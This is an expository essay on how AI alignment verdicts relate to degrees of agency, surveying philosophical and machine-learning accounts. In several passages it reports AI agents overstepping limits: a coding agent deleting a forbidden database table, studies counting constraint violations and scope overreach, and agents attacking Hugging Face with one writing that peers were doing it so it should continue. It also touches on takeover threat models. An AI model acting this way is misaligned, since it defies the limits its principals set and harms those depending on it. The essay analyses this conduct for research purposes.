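# Degrees of agency and whether an AI system can be aligned by degree

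## What an alignment verdict is and why degrees of agency matter to it

AI alignment is research on getting AI systems to act in line with what people want or value. Researchers also call particular systems "aligned" or "misaligned", such as a chatbot that gives honest answers or a trading program that takes risks its owner forbade. Agency, in philosophy, is the capacity to act, and most accounts connect it with the pursuit of goals. Many philosophers and AI researchers think agency comes in degrees, with people having a great deal of it, dogs less, and thermostats very little or none. If they are right, it is unclear how alignment relates to agency. Perhaps only an agent can be aligned or misaligned, in which case researchers have to say how much agency is enough. Or perhaps a system that is only half an agent can only be half misaligned. Alignment may also have little to do with agency.

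An *alignment verdict* is a judgment that a system is aligned, misaligned or neither, relative to some person or standard. The person or group whose aims the system ought to serve is its *principal*. A system can have several principals, and they can want different things. In its account of the constitution that sets out how its language model Claude should behave, Anthropic lists three kinds: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on Claude, and the end users. A shop's chatbot that steers customers towards the more expensive product serves the operator but fails the customer, so a verdict on it means little until someone names the principal.

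### Five systems

A bookkeeper whose employer wants accurate accounts might enter wrong figures because she is ill, because she misunderstood an instruction, or because she is moving money to her own account. Only in the last case would anyone say that her aims differed from her employer's. We would normally call her "dishonest", but "misaligned" also fits.

The next example is a coding agent that works for hours on a company's code. It is a language model inside a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model memory and tools and calls it repeatedly. The engineer has put the production database off limits, but the agent deletes a table in it. Engineers readily call this misalignment. It would be harder for them than for the bookkeeper's employer to show that the agent was after something else and had not simply lost track of the instruction.

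A sheepdog that scatters the flock because it enjoys the chase clearly wants something other than what the shepherd wants. It makes sense to call the dog "misaligned", though a shepherd would say "badly trained". Some readers will rank the dog above the coding agent because its wanting is more obvious, although the coding agent responds to far more of what its principal asks for.

Suppose the language model from the coding agent is used instead to answer one question. A student asks for the boiling point of ethanol, the model gives the wrong figure, and the run ends. We would naturally call this an "error". If the model flattered thousands of students in the same way, we would more readily call it "misaligned", but we would then be describing its general tendencies rather than this one answer.

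The last case is a thermostat set to 20 degrees that lets the room reach 26 because its sensor is faulty. Hardly anyone would seriously call it misaligned, even though the principal is obvious, the target is a number on a dial, and a thermometer can measure the gap. The case lacks any sense in which the thermostat was pursuing 26 degrees.

So the word "aligned" seems to fit less well as we move from the bookkeeper to the thermostat. Vagueness about what the principal wants can't explain this, because the thermostat has the clearest instructions of the five. How people use a word is weak evidence about anything deeper, but it does suggest that at least one common meaning of "aligned" involves more than output that matches a target.

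### What is aligned, and with what

Part of the trouble is that speakers don't say which thing they are judging. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) treats alignment as a relation between two things, and concludes from this that any talk of AI alignment must specify which object has to have a certain property and what that property is.

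Jha and colleagues find three sets of answers in the machine-learning literature. Under the ideal they call Task Reliability, a system's locally measurable behaviour should match the developer's intentions. Under Social Judiciousness, researchers judge deployed systems in realistic settings against some external moral or social standard. Takeover Avoidance concerns the optimisation target of a future, very capable system, meaning the state of affairs it works to bring about. The worry is that the target will lead the system to escape human control. Their main point is that these ideals can conflict. Training a model to make fewer false statements is progress on Task Reliability and often on Social Judiciousness, but it may be a setback for Takeover Avoidance because it makes a system more capable when nobody has checked its aims.

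Jha and colleagues' first question also bears on agency, although they don't use it that way. A thermostat can be judged on its measurable behaviour. A recommender system that polarises its users can be judged in its social setting, and critics can call it misaligned with social values even when it works exactly as its designers wished. Neither judgment depends on whether the system is an agent, but only something that optimises can have an optimisation target. Researchers who worry about takeover have no superhuman system to study, so they work with a substitute that Jha and colleagues propose calling Preference Alignment, under which a system is aligned if it has preference-like states and those preferences are desirable by some normative standard. The first half of that definition comes close to requiring agency, and a well-behaved thermostat does not meet it. Jha and colleagues leave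 open what counts as a preference-like state.

### Doing what the principal wants and trying to do it

A system is aligned under a *behavioural* definition if it does what its principal wants, and under a *motivational* definition if it is trying to do so.

Current practice mostly defines alignment by behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines alignment as making AI meet intended "behaviour, goals, and values" and adds that the present emphasis tends to fall on behaviour. A behavioural definition still needs a target set beforehand. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, separates two senses of "misaligned", deviating from a specified target and producing harmful outcomes. He argues that outcomes alone cannot settle a verdict, because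 an aligned system may do harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to do none. If an AI system had invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000, and transformers later gravely damaged society, a verdict based on consequences would make that system misaligned in retrospect, whatever anyone had wanted or known at the time. Großmann proposes judging alignment as negligence law judges conduct, by what people could know in advance.

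*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) uses a behavioural definition of misalignment. Tang, Chen and colleagues collected 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents and counted as misalignment any breakdown that became visible when the developer objected or corrected the agent. A language model extracted the episodes, and a second pass removed those that the conversation did not support, which left 16,118. The agent violated an explicit constraint in 38% of these, misread what the developer meant in 27%, and went beyond the scope of the request in 10% (one episode can fall under several headings). Human reviewers judged about 93% of a sample to be genuine, so the count is fairly reliable as a count of complaints. It leaves out anything the developer did not notice or fixed without comment. The definition does not depend on any view about what goes on inside the agent,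 so a researcher could apply the same method to a thermostat by counting how often a householder turns it down.

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives the best-known motivational definition, which says that an AI is aligned with an operator H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He later called this *intent alignment*. His model is a human assistant who does her best. She can misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect and still be aligned, because alignment in this sense depends on her motives and not on her knowledge or ability. If she buys apples because she believes H likes them, she is aligned even if H prefers oranges.

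The two definitions can therefore give opposite verdicts on the same event. Tang and colleagues describe a developer who asked for pagination, meaning explicit page navigation, and an agent that built an endlessly scrolling page instead. Their definition counts this as misalignment, while Christiano's counts it as aligned, provided that the agent was trying to do what the developer wanted. We cannot tell from the logs whether it was, and it is not obvious what evidence would settle the question.

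| System | Failure on a behavioural definition | Failure on a motivational definition |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | The accounts are wrong | She is enriching herself |
| Coding agent | It deletes a table that the engineer put off limits | It is pursuing a finished task at the instruction's expense, if it is pursuing anything |
| Sheepdog | The flock scatters | The dog is chasing for its own sake |
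| Model answering one question | The figure is wrong | Hard to say what would count |
| Thermostat | The room is at 26 degrees | Nothing would count |

The middle column is easy to fill in for every row, but the right-hand column can't be filled in near the bottom, where the motivational definition has nothing to apply to.

Christiano acknowledged this difficulty, writing that it may not be meaningful to ask about alignment at all for very low capabilities, for instance if the assistant cannot recognise or communicate with H. He also granted that it is unclear how to apply "intention" or "motive" to an AI system. He rejected inferring a system's motives from the objective that its training optimised, because evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans do not generally aim at it.

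In an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021), he said more loosely that a system is misaligned "if it's not trying to do what we want it to do". Taken literally, this makes even a working thermostat misaligned, because a thermostat isn't trying to do anything. His example was an AI that wants paperclips where people want to flourish, so he probably meant a system that is trying to do something else. A definition that also covers systems that aren't trying to do anything leaves no room for the third possible verdict, that a system is neither aligned nor misaligned.

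The definition is also demanding. Christiano meant it *de dicto*, meaning that the assistant must be trying to do what H wants under that description, whatever that turns out to be. Even a superb sheepdog may not meet this standard. It tries to gather the sheep, which is what the shepherd wants, but it may have no thought of the shepherd's wants. If so, its aim only coincides with the shepherd's, and we have to ask whether that is enough for alignment, a question that did not come up with the bookkeeper.

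A single answer is also hard to give when it is unclear whether the system is an agent. A short forum note, *What does it mean to align an LLM?*, treats alignment as clear for an agent. If a system consistently steers its environment towards certain states, those states are its goal, and it is aligned if we value them. For a large language model (LLM), the note offers several readings. If the model's words are its actions, alignment means getting it to say nice things. If the words are closer to thoughts, an aligned model is one from which people can easily build aligned agents. A stricter proposal is that an aligned model can never serve as the thinking part of a misaligned agent. Under the last two readings, the verdict depends on a larger system that has the agency the bare model seems to lack. *Artificial Id* (2026), a paper on agents that persist and adapt over time, similarly widens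 the unit of alignment from model behaviour to sequences of actions, and then to the whole lasting system.

Motivational language starts to be useful for explaining what long-running agents do. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into an attack by OpenAI agents on the company Hugging Face. One agent wrote that the exploit lay outside the intended scope, and then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This makes a misread instruction a poor explanation of the agent's behaviour. It remains open to dispute whether the agent's words reflect a motive or are only text that accompanied the behaviour.

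### The standard account of agency

"Trying" is a word about action, and philosophers have a standard account of action, which comes from Elizabeth Anscombe and especially Donald Davidson. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, something is an intentional action if the right mental states cause it in the right way. These states make the action reasonable from the agent's own point of view, and are typically a desire for some end and a belief about how to reach it. For example, you want light and believe that the switch will give you light, and this desire and belief cause your hand to move. If the light also alerts a burglar, you alerted him, but not intentionally. On this account, an agent is a being with the internal organisation to act intentionally.

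Many philosophers find this too narrow as an account of agency in general. Davidson thought that beliefs and desires require language, which rules out the sheepdog. Others ascribe them to animals wherever that best explains what the animals do, but simpler organisms also seem to act, and it is doubtful that a bacterium represents anything. Whether a machine can be an agent on this account depends on what it takes to have a belief. Daniel Dennett held that we may ascribe beliefs and desires wherever doing so predicts behaviour well, and nothing obvious in that view rules out artificial agents. Realists require the right internal states and doubt that artificial systems have them. A looser account of agency can still exclude machines. In 2009, Barandiaran and colleagues proposed a *minimal agency* that needs no mental representation, only a unified entity that regulates its exchanges with its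 surroundings according to a goal or norm of its own. They count bacteria as agents but exclude artificial systems, even a coding agent that works for ten hours, because they also require metabolic self-maintenance.

One can keep Davidson's account for intentional action and also allow more basic kinds of agency. Gradualist theories go further and place all these kinds on a continuum.

### Three views of the connection

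A motivational definition of alignment gives verdicts only on agents. If agency were all or nothing, this would divide systems cleanly into those that can be judged aligned or misaligned and those that can't. If agency comes in degrees, it is not obvious how much of it a system needs before it can be judged, or whether there is a sharp threshold. Someone who wants only a behavioural definition can ignore this problem.

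The choice can affect how researchers score systems. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) contains a formula for "aligned agency":

$$S_{\text{aligned}} = S_{\text{cap}} \cdot \exp\Big(-\beta \sum_t \text{sev}(b_t)\Big)$$

$S_{\text{cap}}$ measures how much organised agency a system shows over a run. The sum adds up the severity of its violations at each step $t$, and the positive constant $\beta$ sets how heavily they count. A system with a capability score of 0.2 and no violations gets 0.2, about the same as a system with a capability score of 0.9 whose violations bring the exponent to −1.5. The combined score therefore doesn't distinguish a simple system that kept to its mandate from a powerful one that repeatedly broke it, and the paper itself recommends that evaluators assess capability and alignment with the mandate separately.

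Three views of the connection are available to someone who thinks that agency matters to the verdict.

On the *threshold view*, alignment verdicts apply fully to systems above some minimum degree of agency and not at all to systems below it. The thermostat gets no verdict, while a coding agent above the minimum is aligned or misaligned in the same sense as the bookkeeper.

On the *proportional view*, alignment verdicts apply to a system to the extent that it is an agent. If the coding agent is less of an agent than the bookkeeper, then "misaligned" is less true of it than of her, even if both ignored the same instruction.

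On the *two-part view*, a system needs some agency to be judged aligned or misaligned at all, but beyond that, its degree of alignment doesn't depend on its degree of agency. A good sheepdog could then be better aligned with its shepherd than a bookkeeper is with her employer, even though the dog is less of an agent.

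## Agency as a continuum from thermostats to people

The proportional view makes sense only if one system can be more of an agent than another. Gradualists agree that it can, but they disagree about what increases along the continuum. Some think it is how much a system believes about its surroundings, and others think it is how much control the system has over its own behaviour. They also disagree about whether a thermostat belongs on the continuum.

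### Thermostats with beliefs

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that even a thermostat has beliefs. He ascribed three to it (that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is OK), along with the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heating is on. McCarthy admitted that we can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it, because its mechanism is so simple. He still thought the ascription was legitimate, and a trivial case makes it easier to see what we are doing when we ascribe beliefs to more complicated machines.

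If McCarthy is right, the thermostat comes close to meeting the standard account of action, because it has a belief and a goal that together make it switch on the boiler. The philosopher John Searle replied in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this is false.

In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett started with an ordinary thermostat and improved it bit by bit. The thermostat has only a slight connection to rooms and heat. Attached to different equipment, it could regulate the water level in a tank, so nothing inside it makes its states about temperature. Dennett imagined giving it an eye to notice shivering people, an ear so that they could tell it how cold they were, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December. He also gave it more to do, such as buying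 fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition reduces the number of environments in which the device could work, and after enough of them it seems natural to say that it has beliefs about one particular house. Dennett held that there is "no magic moment" at which the device begins to represent the world. On his account, systems differ in how closely their internal states fit one environment, and people are far ahead of thermostats on the same scale.

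### Agency in simple organisms

Philosophers of biology mostly don't count thermostats as agents. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, calls a system *purposive* if it reaches its goals across a range of conditions, by either holding or changing its course. A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns left when the gazelle does, and would have turned right if the gazelle had. Thermostats and guided missiles are purposive too, but their designers gave them their goals. Fulda counts only systems with their own goals as agents, including amoebae that hunt other microbes.

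Barandiaran and his co-authors set three conditions for minimal agency, which together define what a system needs to have a goal of its own. *Individuality* means the system produces or sustains itself and so separates itself from its surroundings. *Normativity* means some things are good or bad for the system because it can fall apart. *Interactional asymmetry* means the system, more than its surroundings, is the source of what it does. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, illustrate the conditions with a bacterium that swims towards sugar. Its metabolism builds the cell and its membrane, sugar keeps the metabolism going while poisons damage it, and the bacterium adjusts its own movement accordingly. They add that a self-sustaining network of habits can also give a creature an identity to preserve, as metabolism does, and they think much of human agency works this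 way.

Tyler Burge requires less of an agent in *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009). For him, the simplest agency is coordinated behaviour by a whole organism that comes from its central capacities for behaviour. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, acts when it swims away from something harmful, but not when it digests food. It can act without perceiving or representing anything.

Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who studies apes and children, sets a higher threshold for agency. In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), he does not count bacteria or simple worms as agents, because they respond to stimuli without flexibly directing their behaviour towards goals. He describes four levels, using living animals as stand-ins for extinct ancestors. Lizards are goal-directed agents, which decide whether to act and keep track of the result. Squirrels are intentional agents, which can also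 hold back and compare possible actions before choosing. Great apes are rational agents, which can monitor and revise their own decision-making. Humans are socially normative agents, who form joint goals and hold one another to shared standards. Each level adds a new kind of control to the earlier ones, so the scale rises in steps, and it would be odd to treat a lower level as a fraction of human agency.

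Babcock and McShea offer the smoothest scale in *Agency as Internal Control* (2024). They distinguish moving towards a goal from directing oneself there. A larger structure around a thing, which they call a *field*, can steer it. Gravity steers a rock down a well, and polarised light in the sky steers a dung beetle away from the dung pile. A swimmer carried out to sea by a current moves towards a goal in their sense, but she isn't acting. If she swims out to escape noisy children, she is acting, because a large-scale state of her own brain steers her by controlling smaller motor centres within it.

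Babcock and McShea define agency as this kind of steering when it takes place inside the system. Its degree rises roughly with the number of internal control systems and how deeply they are nested. The rock has almost no agency. A hurricane has some, because its rotating winds shape the eye and the wall of cloud around it. A bacterium controls its flagellum, the whip-like tail that propels it. A beetle has many control systems running in parallel, and people have far more. Babcock and McShea treat the scale as a rule of thumb, since a complicated internal structure makes a high degree of agency likely but doesn't guarantee it.

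In their account, guidance from outside reduces agency. They accept the strange consequence that a beetle that wanders aimlessly because an experimenter has covered its eyes has more agency than one that follows the light. By the same reasoning, a coding agent that closely follows its principal's instructions should have less agency than an otherwise identical one that ignores them. On the proportional view, the word "aligned" would then apply less to the obedient agent because it obeys. That seems backwards, so someone who holds the proportional view would do better with a different account of agency.

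### The argument from small steps

Part of the appeal of gradualism comes from an argument about evolution:

1. Agents evolved from things that were not agents, by small steps.
2. No single step turned a non-agent into an agent.
3. Therefore, agency comes in degrees.

Dennett's thermostat argument has nearly the same form, except that the changes are made by an engineer rather than by evolution. Babcock and McShea rely on a looser version when they say that graded agency fits "the continuous variation we see in virtually everything".

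Even if every step was small, one of them may have made the difference. Water cooled a tenth of a degree at a time still freezes at a particular point. Someone who accepts the three conditions for minimal agency could say something similar about the first organisms. Suppose that a set of chemical reactions can sustain itself only when each reaction supplies what another one needs. Adding the last missing reaction would be a small chemical change, but self-maintenance would begin there. Whether life did begin this way is a question for chemists, and the fact that evolution is gradual doesn't answer it.

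Even if no single step in evolution turned non-agents into agents, it doesn't follow that agency has degrees. No generation of our ancestors was the first human one, yet people alive today are all equally human. The lack of a decisive step shows at most that agency has no sharp boundary. It may not show even that, because the sorites paradox uses similar reasoning to conclude that a single grain of sand is a heap. To show that agency has degrees, we also need to show that it consists in something a system can have more or less of, such as internal control. But then gradualism rests on that account of agency, and the evolutionary history adds little.

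### Degrees, boundaries and zero

The claims that agency has degrees, that it has no sharp boundary, and that everything has some of it are distinct, though writers often conflate them. Debt has degrees but also a sharp boundary, since owing even a penny puts someone in debt. Our ancestry seems to have no sharp boundary where humans began, but no one today is more human than anyone else. A continuum can also have a true zero, as when a car slows smoothly to a stop.

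Whether everything has some agency depends mostly on how low the minimum requirement is set. The sociologists Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer distinguish causal, contingent and intentional agency, in a model that *Extended Creativity* (2025) applies to creative work with AI. Causal agency is only the capacity to produce effects, which a falling rock has. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) mentions other broad uses of the word, such as the biologist Michael Levin's argument that even memories can count as agents. Babcock and McShea come close to saying that everything has some agency when they write that the rock has "little agency". But they also write that it controls no part of itself, which by their own measure should mean it has no agency.

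One can also believe that agency comes in degrees and still set a minimum for counting as an agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* scores systems on a long list of features and gives the thermostat partial credit for sensing the effect of its own switching. But the thermostat falls below what the paper calls the agenthood minimum, because it compares the temperature with a setpoint without appraising whether a difference matters.

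The proportional view requires agency to come in degrees, though it allows a sharp boundary between having no agency and having some. The threshold view is also compatible with degrees, but if there is no sharp boundary, its defenders have to decide where to put the line. If everything had some agency, a threshold of "any agency at all" would exclude nothing, and on the proportional view a thermostat with a faulty sensor could be very slightly misaligned.

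### Agency as all or nothing

Barandiaran and Almendros use the three conditions to argue that ChatGPT is not an agent at all. They grant that it could easily count as one under functionalism, which defines mental states by the role they play in a system, so their argument depends on rejecting functionalism.

By their conditions, ChatGPT lacks individuality because people have to build and maintain it, and it is unclear whether the candidate agent would be the input text, the trained network or the hardware. It lacks norms of its own because nothing is at stake for it, and the error signal that shaped it in training came from outside. As a sign of this, they note that a language model can often identify its own mistake when asked but doesn't notice it otherwise. ChatGPT also mostly reacts to prompts. They conclude that it is an automaton, a "library-that-talks". It has no purposes, though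 its output has the structure of purposeful writing because it learned from such writing.

The point about mistakes is less convincing now that coding agents test their own programs and rewrite them when the tests fail, without a person pointing out each error. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that their condition concerns who chooses the goal and the standard of success, and that people chose both for these agents.

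They also considered scaffolds, including ones that make a model plan and check its own work. Without these, they write, GPT resembles the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and runs his life from notes. They accept that a scaffold makes the system more of a source of its own behaviour. But they deny that this makes it an agent while it lacks individuality and norms of its own. So one of their conditions for agency, being the source of one's own behaviour, comes in degrees, although they treat agency itself as something a system either has or lacks.

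Barandiaran has kept this position as the products have changed. In *Incorporating Machine-Others*, Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026) discuss tools such as OpenClaw and Claude CoWork, which users can give tasks like managing a calendar. They grant that language models adapt to their users and build on their own web searches and notes, but they still call these systems non-autonomous and refer readers to the earlier paper for the argument. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) similarly deny that current AI systems have genuine agency, partly because they operate within objectives that people programmed.

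*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also grounds norms in an organism's need to maintain itself, but it is more accommodating. It allows that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, captures an important aspect of normativity, because evaluation becomes part of the system's continuing interaction with its environment. If that is right, a machine may be able to partly meet the condition that looked hardest for it.

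According to Barandiaran and Almendros, a system that could create its own norms might adopt ours, but it might also revolt, which they think raises problems of alignment and safety. They suggest that current models' lack of genuine agency may even be an intended safety feature. Yet the coding agent that deleted an off-limits table did not need norms of its own to do damage, so if only autonomous agents can be misaligned, we need another term for that kind of failure.

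van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, propose a threshold that requires neither life nor consciousness. What an agent does must depend on its own accessible history, on its environment, and on a repertoire of possible actions that it can extend, and its actions must change these in turn. It must also develop new goals. A capuchin monkey that has learned to get food by cracking things open with a stone may go on to try the stone on all sorts of other objects.

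Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil applied this test to two systems from 2023. Coscientist, a program built around GPT-4, planned and carried out chemical experiments using web search, a documentation reader, a code runner and laboratory equipment. It fell short because its set of tools was fixed and its memory did not last beyond the experiment. The characters in Smallville, a simulated town run on a language model, did better. Each kept a record of its experiences, drew conclusions from it and planned its day, and those who accepted an invitation to a Valentine's party changed their plans. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think there is a case for calling these characters genuine agents, but only inside the simulation.

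They also hold that single-celled organisms react according to their kind and not from individual experience, so by their test a bacterium is not an agent. Barandiaran and Almendros would disagree on both cases, counting the bacterium as an agent but not the Smallville character, even though both accounts treat agency as all or nothing.

John Symons and Syed Abumusab proposed in 2024 that studying language models by dimensions and degrees of agency would be more useful than drawing a line between agents and non-agents. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil reply that having some agent-like qualities is categorically different from being an agent, because we rely on machines and keep fail-safes in place, whereas we trust agents and give them responsibilities. This is a good reason to want a line, but it is weak evidence that agency itself has one. The law sets a voting age, for example, even though people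 mature gradually.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil expected systems meeting their conditions might exist by the time their paper came out. A coding agent that keeps notes between sessions and writes new tools for itself has a longer history and a more adaptable repertoire than Coscientist did. It is harder to tell whether it forms new goals or only finds new steps towards the goal someone gave it. Such a system is hard to place on a single scale, and *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) instead describes agency along several dimensions.

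## Agency as a profile on several dimensions

The sheepdog starts moving without a prompt, while the coding agent plans further ahead. Asking which is more of an agent may be like asking whether a marathon runner is fitter than a weightlifter. An *agency profile* records a system's position on each of several dimensions and leaves open whether they add up to a single amount. *Understanding Artificial Agency*, by the philosopher Leonard Dung, develops the idea most fully. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on describing the agency of AI systems, gives one reason for it: autonomy and goal-directedness, the two properties AI researchers usually have in mind, aren't enough for everything we want a concept of agency to do.

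### Dung's five dimensions

*Goal-directedness*, in its minimal form, means that a system tends towards certain states in many different situations and returns to them when disturbed. Dung follows Dennett in holding that a system has a goal if ascribing the goal helps us to predict, understand or control its behaviour. All living things qualify, and so does a chess program. A pocket calculator doesn't, because it doesn't tend towards any particular state. A thermostat is probably a borderline case that just qualifies, since we can predict it almost as well from its mechanism. In the high form, the system represents how valuable different outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and chooses its actions on that basis. A system that acts from habit has only learned which actions tend to be rewarded. Psychologists distinguish the two in animals by spoiling a food that an animal has learned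 to work for. If the animal then works less for the food without relearning the task, the value of the outcome was guiding its behaviour.

A system has minimal *autonomy* if it can set itself in motion. Animals and many video-game characters can do this, but a television needs someone to switch it on and ChatGPT needs a prompt. High autonomy also requires a system to rely more on what it has learned than on what its designer or genes supplied. Cats have high autonomy because they behave flexibly and acquire new preferences during their lives.

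*Efficacy* is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help. A language model that only produces text has none, because a person has to act on the text. Efficacy is low if the system controls a physical or virtual environment while a human supervises and corrects it. It is high if the system acts successfully on the physical world without human help or monitoring.

Minimal *planning* requires a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, meaning that the system values an outcome for what it leads to later. Hard-wired sequences of behaviour don't count as planning. Scrub jays have this sensitivity, and reinforcement-learning systems acquire it because they are trained to maximise total reward rather than immediate reward. The further ahead a system can plan coherently, the higher it scores on this dimension.

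*Intentionality* is acting for reasons, roughly in Davidson's sense. Dung spells out only a high form of it. The system must have beliefs, meaning informational states that it can combine with different motives and revise in light of evidence. It must also be able to reflect on its reasons as reasons, and endorse or revise them. Dung thinks these abilities together are enough for intentional agency, but leaves open whether less demanding ones could also be enough. Humans have intentionality, and perhaps some intelligent animals do too. As Dung defines them, none of the dimensions requires consciousness.

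### Dominance and the zero condition

One profile *dominates* another if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Dung holds that A has more agency than B if A's profile dominates B's. This is only a sufficient condition. But he also denies that it always makes sense to ask which of two systems has more agency, and the only other way he interprets the question is as tacitly about one particular dimension. So it is natural to read him as also holding that A has more agency overall *only* if its profile dominates B's.

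Experimenters can use dominance to vary agency without deciding how the dimensions trade off. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) does this in experiments on how people judge AI's causal role. In each comparison, the more agentic system is more autonomous but has the same efficacy, generality and goal complexity as the other.

Dung's other rule is that a system without minimal goal-directedness has no agency. The hard case is a robot that chooses its movements at random, since it starts itself and pushes things around. Dung grants that, strictly speaking, it may behave autonomously and efficaciously. But he thinks that real independence from outside control requires goals of one's own, so he gives the robot zero on every dimension. A critic could reasonably say that the robot has two of the five ingredients and lacks the most important one,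 but it still wouldn't be an agent under Dung's rule.

The rule sets a low minimum, and other multidimensional accounts require more. In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) requires a system to have a lasting and measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep a representation of its surroundings from one interaction to the next. Bent then grades systems that meet all three requirements on five further dimensions. An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner meets them, but a basic chatbot doesn't. A language model with tools may or may not, depending on how its developers have integrated the tools. The agenthood minimum in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, which the thermostat failed to meet, requires five elements to be at least partly present: a standing intent, perception of the situation, appraisal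 of what matters, selection among actions within constraints, and revision after feedback. These accounts all treat agency as a matter of degree, but they differ on which systems have any.

### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) set out to create profiles that regulators could use. They graded agents from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They adapted the autonomy scale from the one engineers use for self-driving cars.

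| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | One automated task, with direct oversight of everything else | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | A range of tasks, with the principal ready to take over | One goal that needs a more complex sequence of actions | A family of closely related tasks |
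| 3 | Most tasks, with the principal's input on critical decisions | Subgoals, pursued fairly directly | Several domains that call for different abilities |
| 4 | All tasks in certain circumstances | Many subgoals that it has to balance and put in order | Most human cognitive domains |
| 5 | All tasks without oversight | Also generates its own goals without limit | All human cognitive tasks |

Efficacy comes from a matrix that combines an agent's impact within its environment with the kind of environment it is. Impact can be constrained, intermediate or comprehensive. The environment can be simulated, mediated (the agent affects the world through people) or physical. If we number each trio from 1 to 3, every cell of the matrix follows from one formula:

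$$E = \text{impact} + \text{environment} - 1$$

An agent that can only observe scores 0 for efficacy in every environment. An agent with comprehensive control of a simulation scores 3, the same as an agent with very limited control over physical objects, so the efficacy score already trades off degree of control against type of environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the matrix initial guidance and accept that the relative weight of the environments may need adjusting for particular uses.

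They then drew up profiles of four systems. AlphaGo beat the world's best players at the board game Go. ChatGPT-3.5 answered messages without tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could also operate a computer, and Waymo runs self-driving taxis.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
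| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Coding agent, 2026 (estimate) | 3–4 | 3–4 | 4 | 3 |

Claude 3.5 scores at least as high as ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo on every dimension and higher than each on at least one, and the same is true of Waymo compared with AlphaGo. In the other three pairs, each system scores higher than the other on at least one dimension. Different authors can also define the same dimension very differently. ChatGPT-3.5 gets a 2 for autonomy here because it can compose answers and solve problems by itself within a conversation, and a 2 for efficacy because its answers influence people. On Dung's definitions it has neither autonomy nor efficacy, because it waits for a prompt and can act only through its readers.

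The first four rows are now historical. The last is an estimate for agents such as Claude Code, OpenClaw and Cursor Agent, which work through software tools, websites and terminals. Chai and Railton (2025) describe this kind of system in a July 2026 update to their working paper, *Agency in Humans and AI*. They write that most modern agents have components for reasoning, planning, memory and tool use, though people still supply most of the end goals. That suggests a 4 for goal complexity, because the agent manages many subgoals without generating its own ends, and at least a 3 for generality. Autonomy is 3 if the agent stops to ask about critical decisions, and 4 if its user lets it finish some kinds of job alone.

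Efficacy is harder to score because live software doesn't fit any of the three environments (simulated, mediated and physical). When the coding agent deleted a table in the production database, no person carried out the deletion, no tangible object moved, and nobody could simply reset the system like a simulation. An intermediate impact scores 3 if we class the database as mediated, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mostly did for Claude 3.5, and 4 if we class it as physical because the damage can be permanent.

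If the 2026 agent gets the lower score on both uncertain dimensions, it has the same profile as Claude 3.5, which suggests that the levels are too coarse to show about two years of progress. If it gets the higher score on both, it dominates Waymo. Whether a coding agent is more of an agent than a self-driving taxi can therefore depend on how someone classifies a database.

### Two more lists

Chai, a computer scientist, and Railton, a philosopher, describe agency in terms of seven capacities, each on a potentially continuous scale. *Representation* is the capacity to detect features of the environment, of the system itself and of the actions open to it. *Goal-directedness* is the capacity to have goals and put resources into reaching them. *Expectation* combines these two to assign expected values to possible actions, and *decision-making* selects and starts one. *Planning and self-monitoring*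 extends this to sequences of actions over time. *Learning* means noticing when results differ from expectations and revising the expectations. *Autonomy* is the capacity to exercise the other six without outside control.

Chai and Railton give two examples of low profiles. A sponge larva has only the precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on the reef to attach itself. A smart robot vacuum learns a map of the room and switches itself on when the floor is dusty. They see little reason to deny that either is an agent, provided we keep its limits in mind. A grain of sand might trace the same path as the larva, but only because the current carries it.

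Some of these seven dimensions depend on others, unlike Dung's last four, which are independent. Expectation requires representation and goals, and autonomy requires the other capacities. Chai and Railton regard the seven as a connected group that lets a system pursue a goal over time and under varying conditions.

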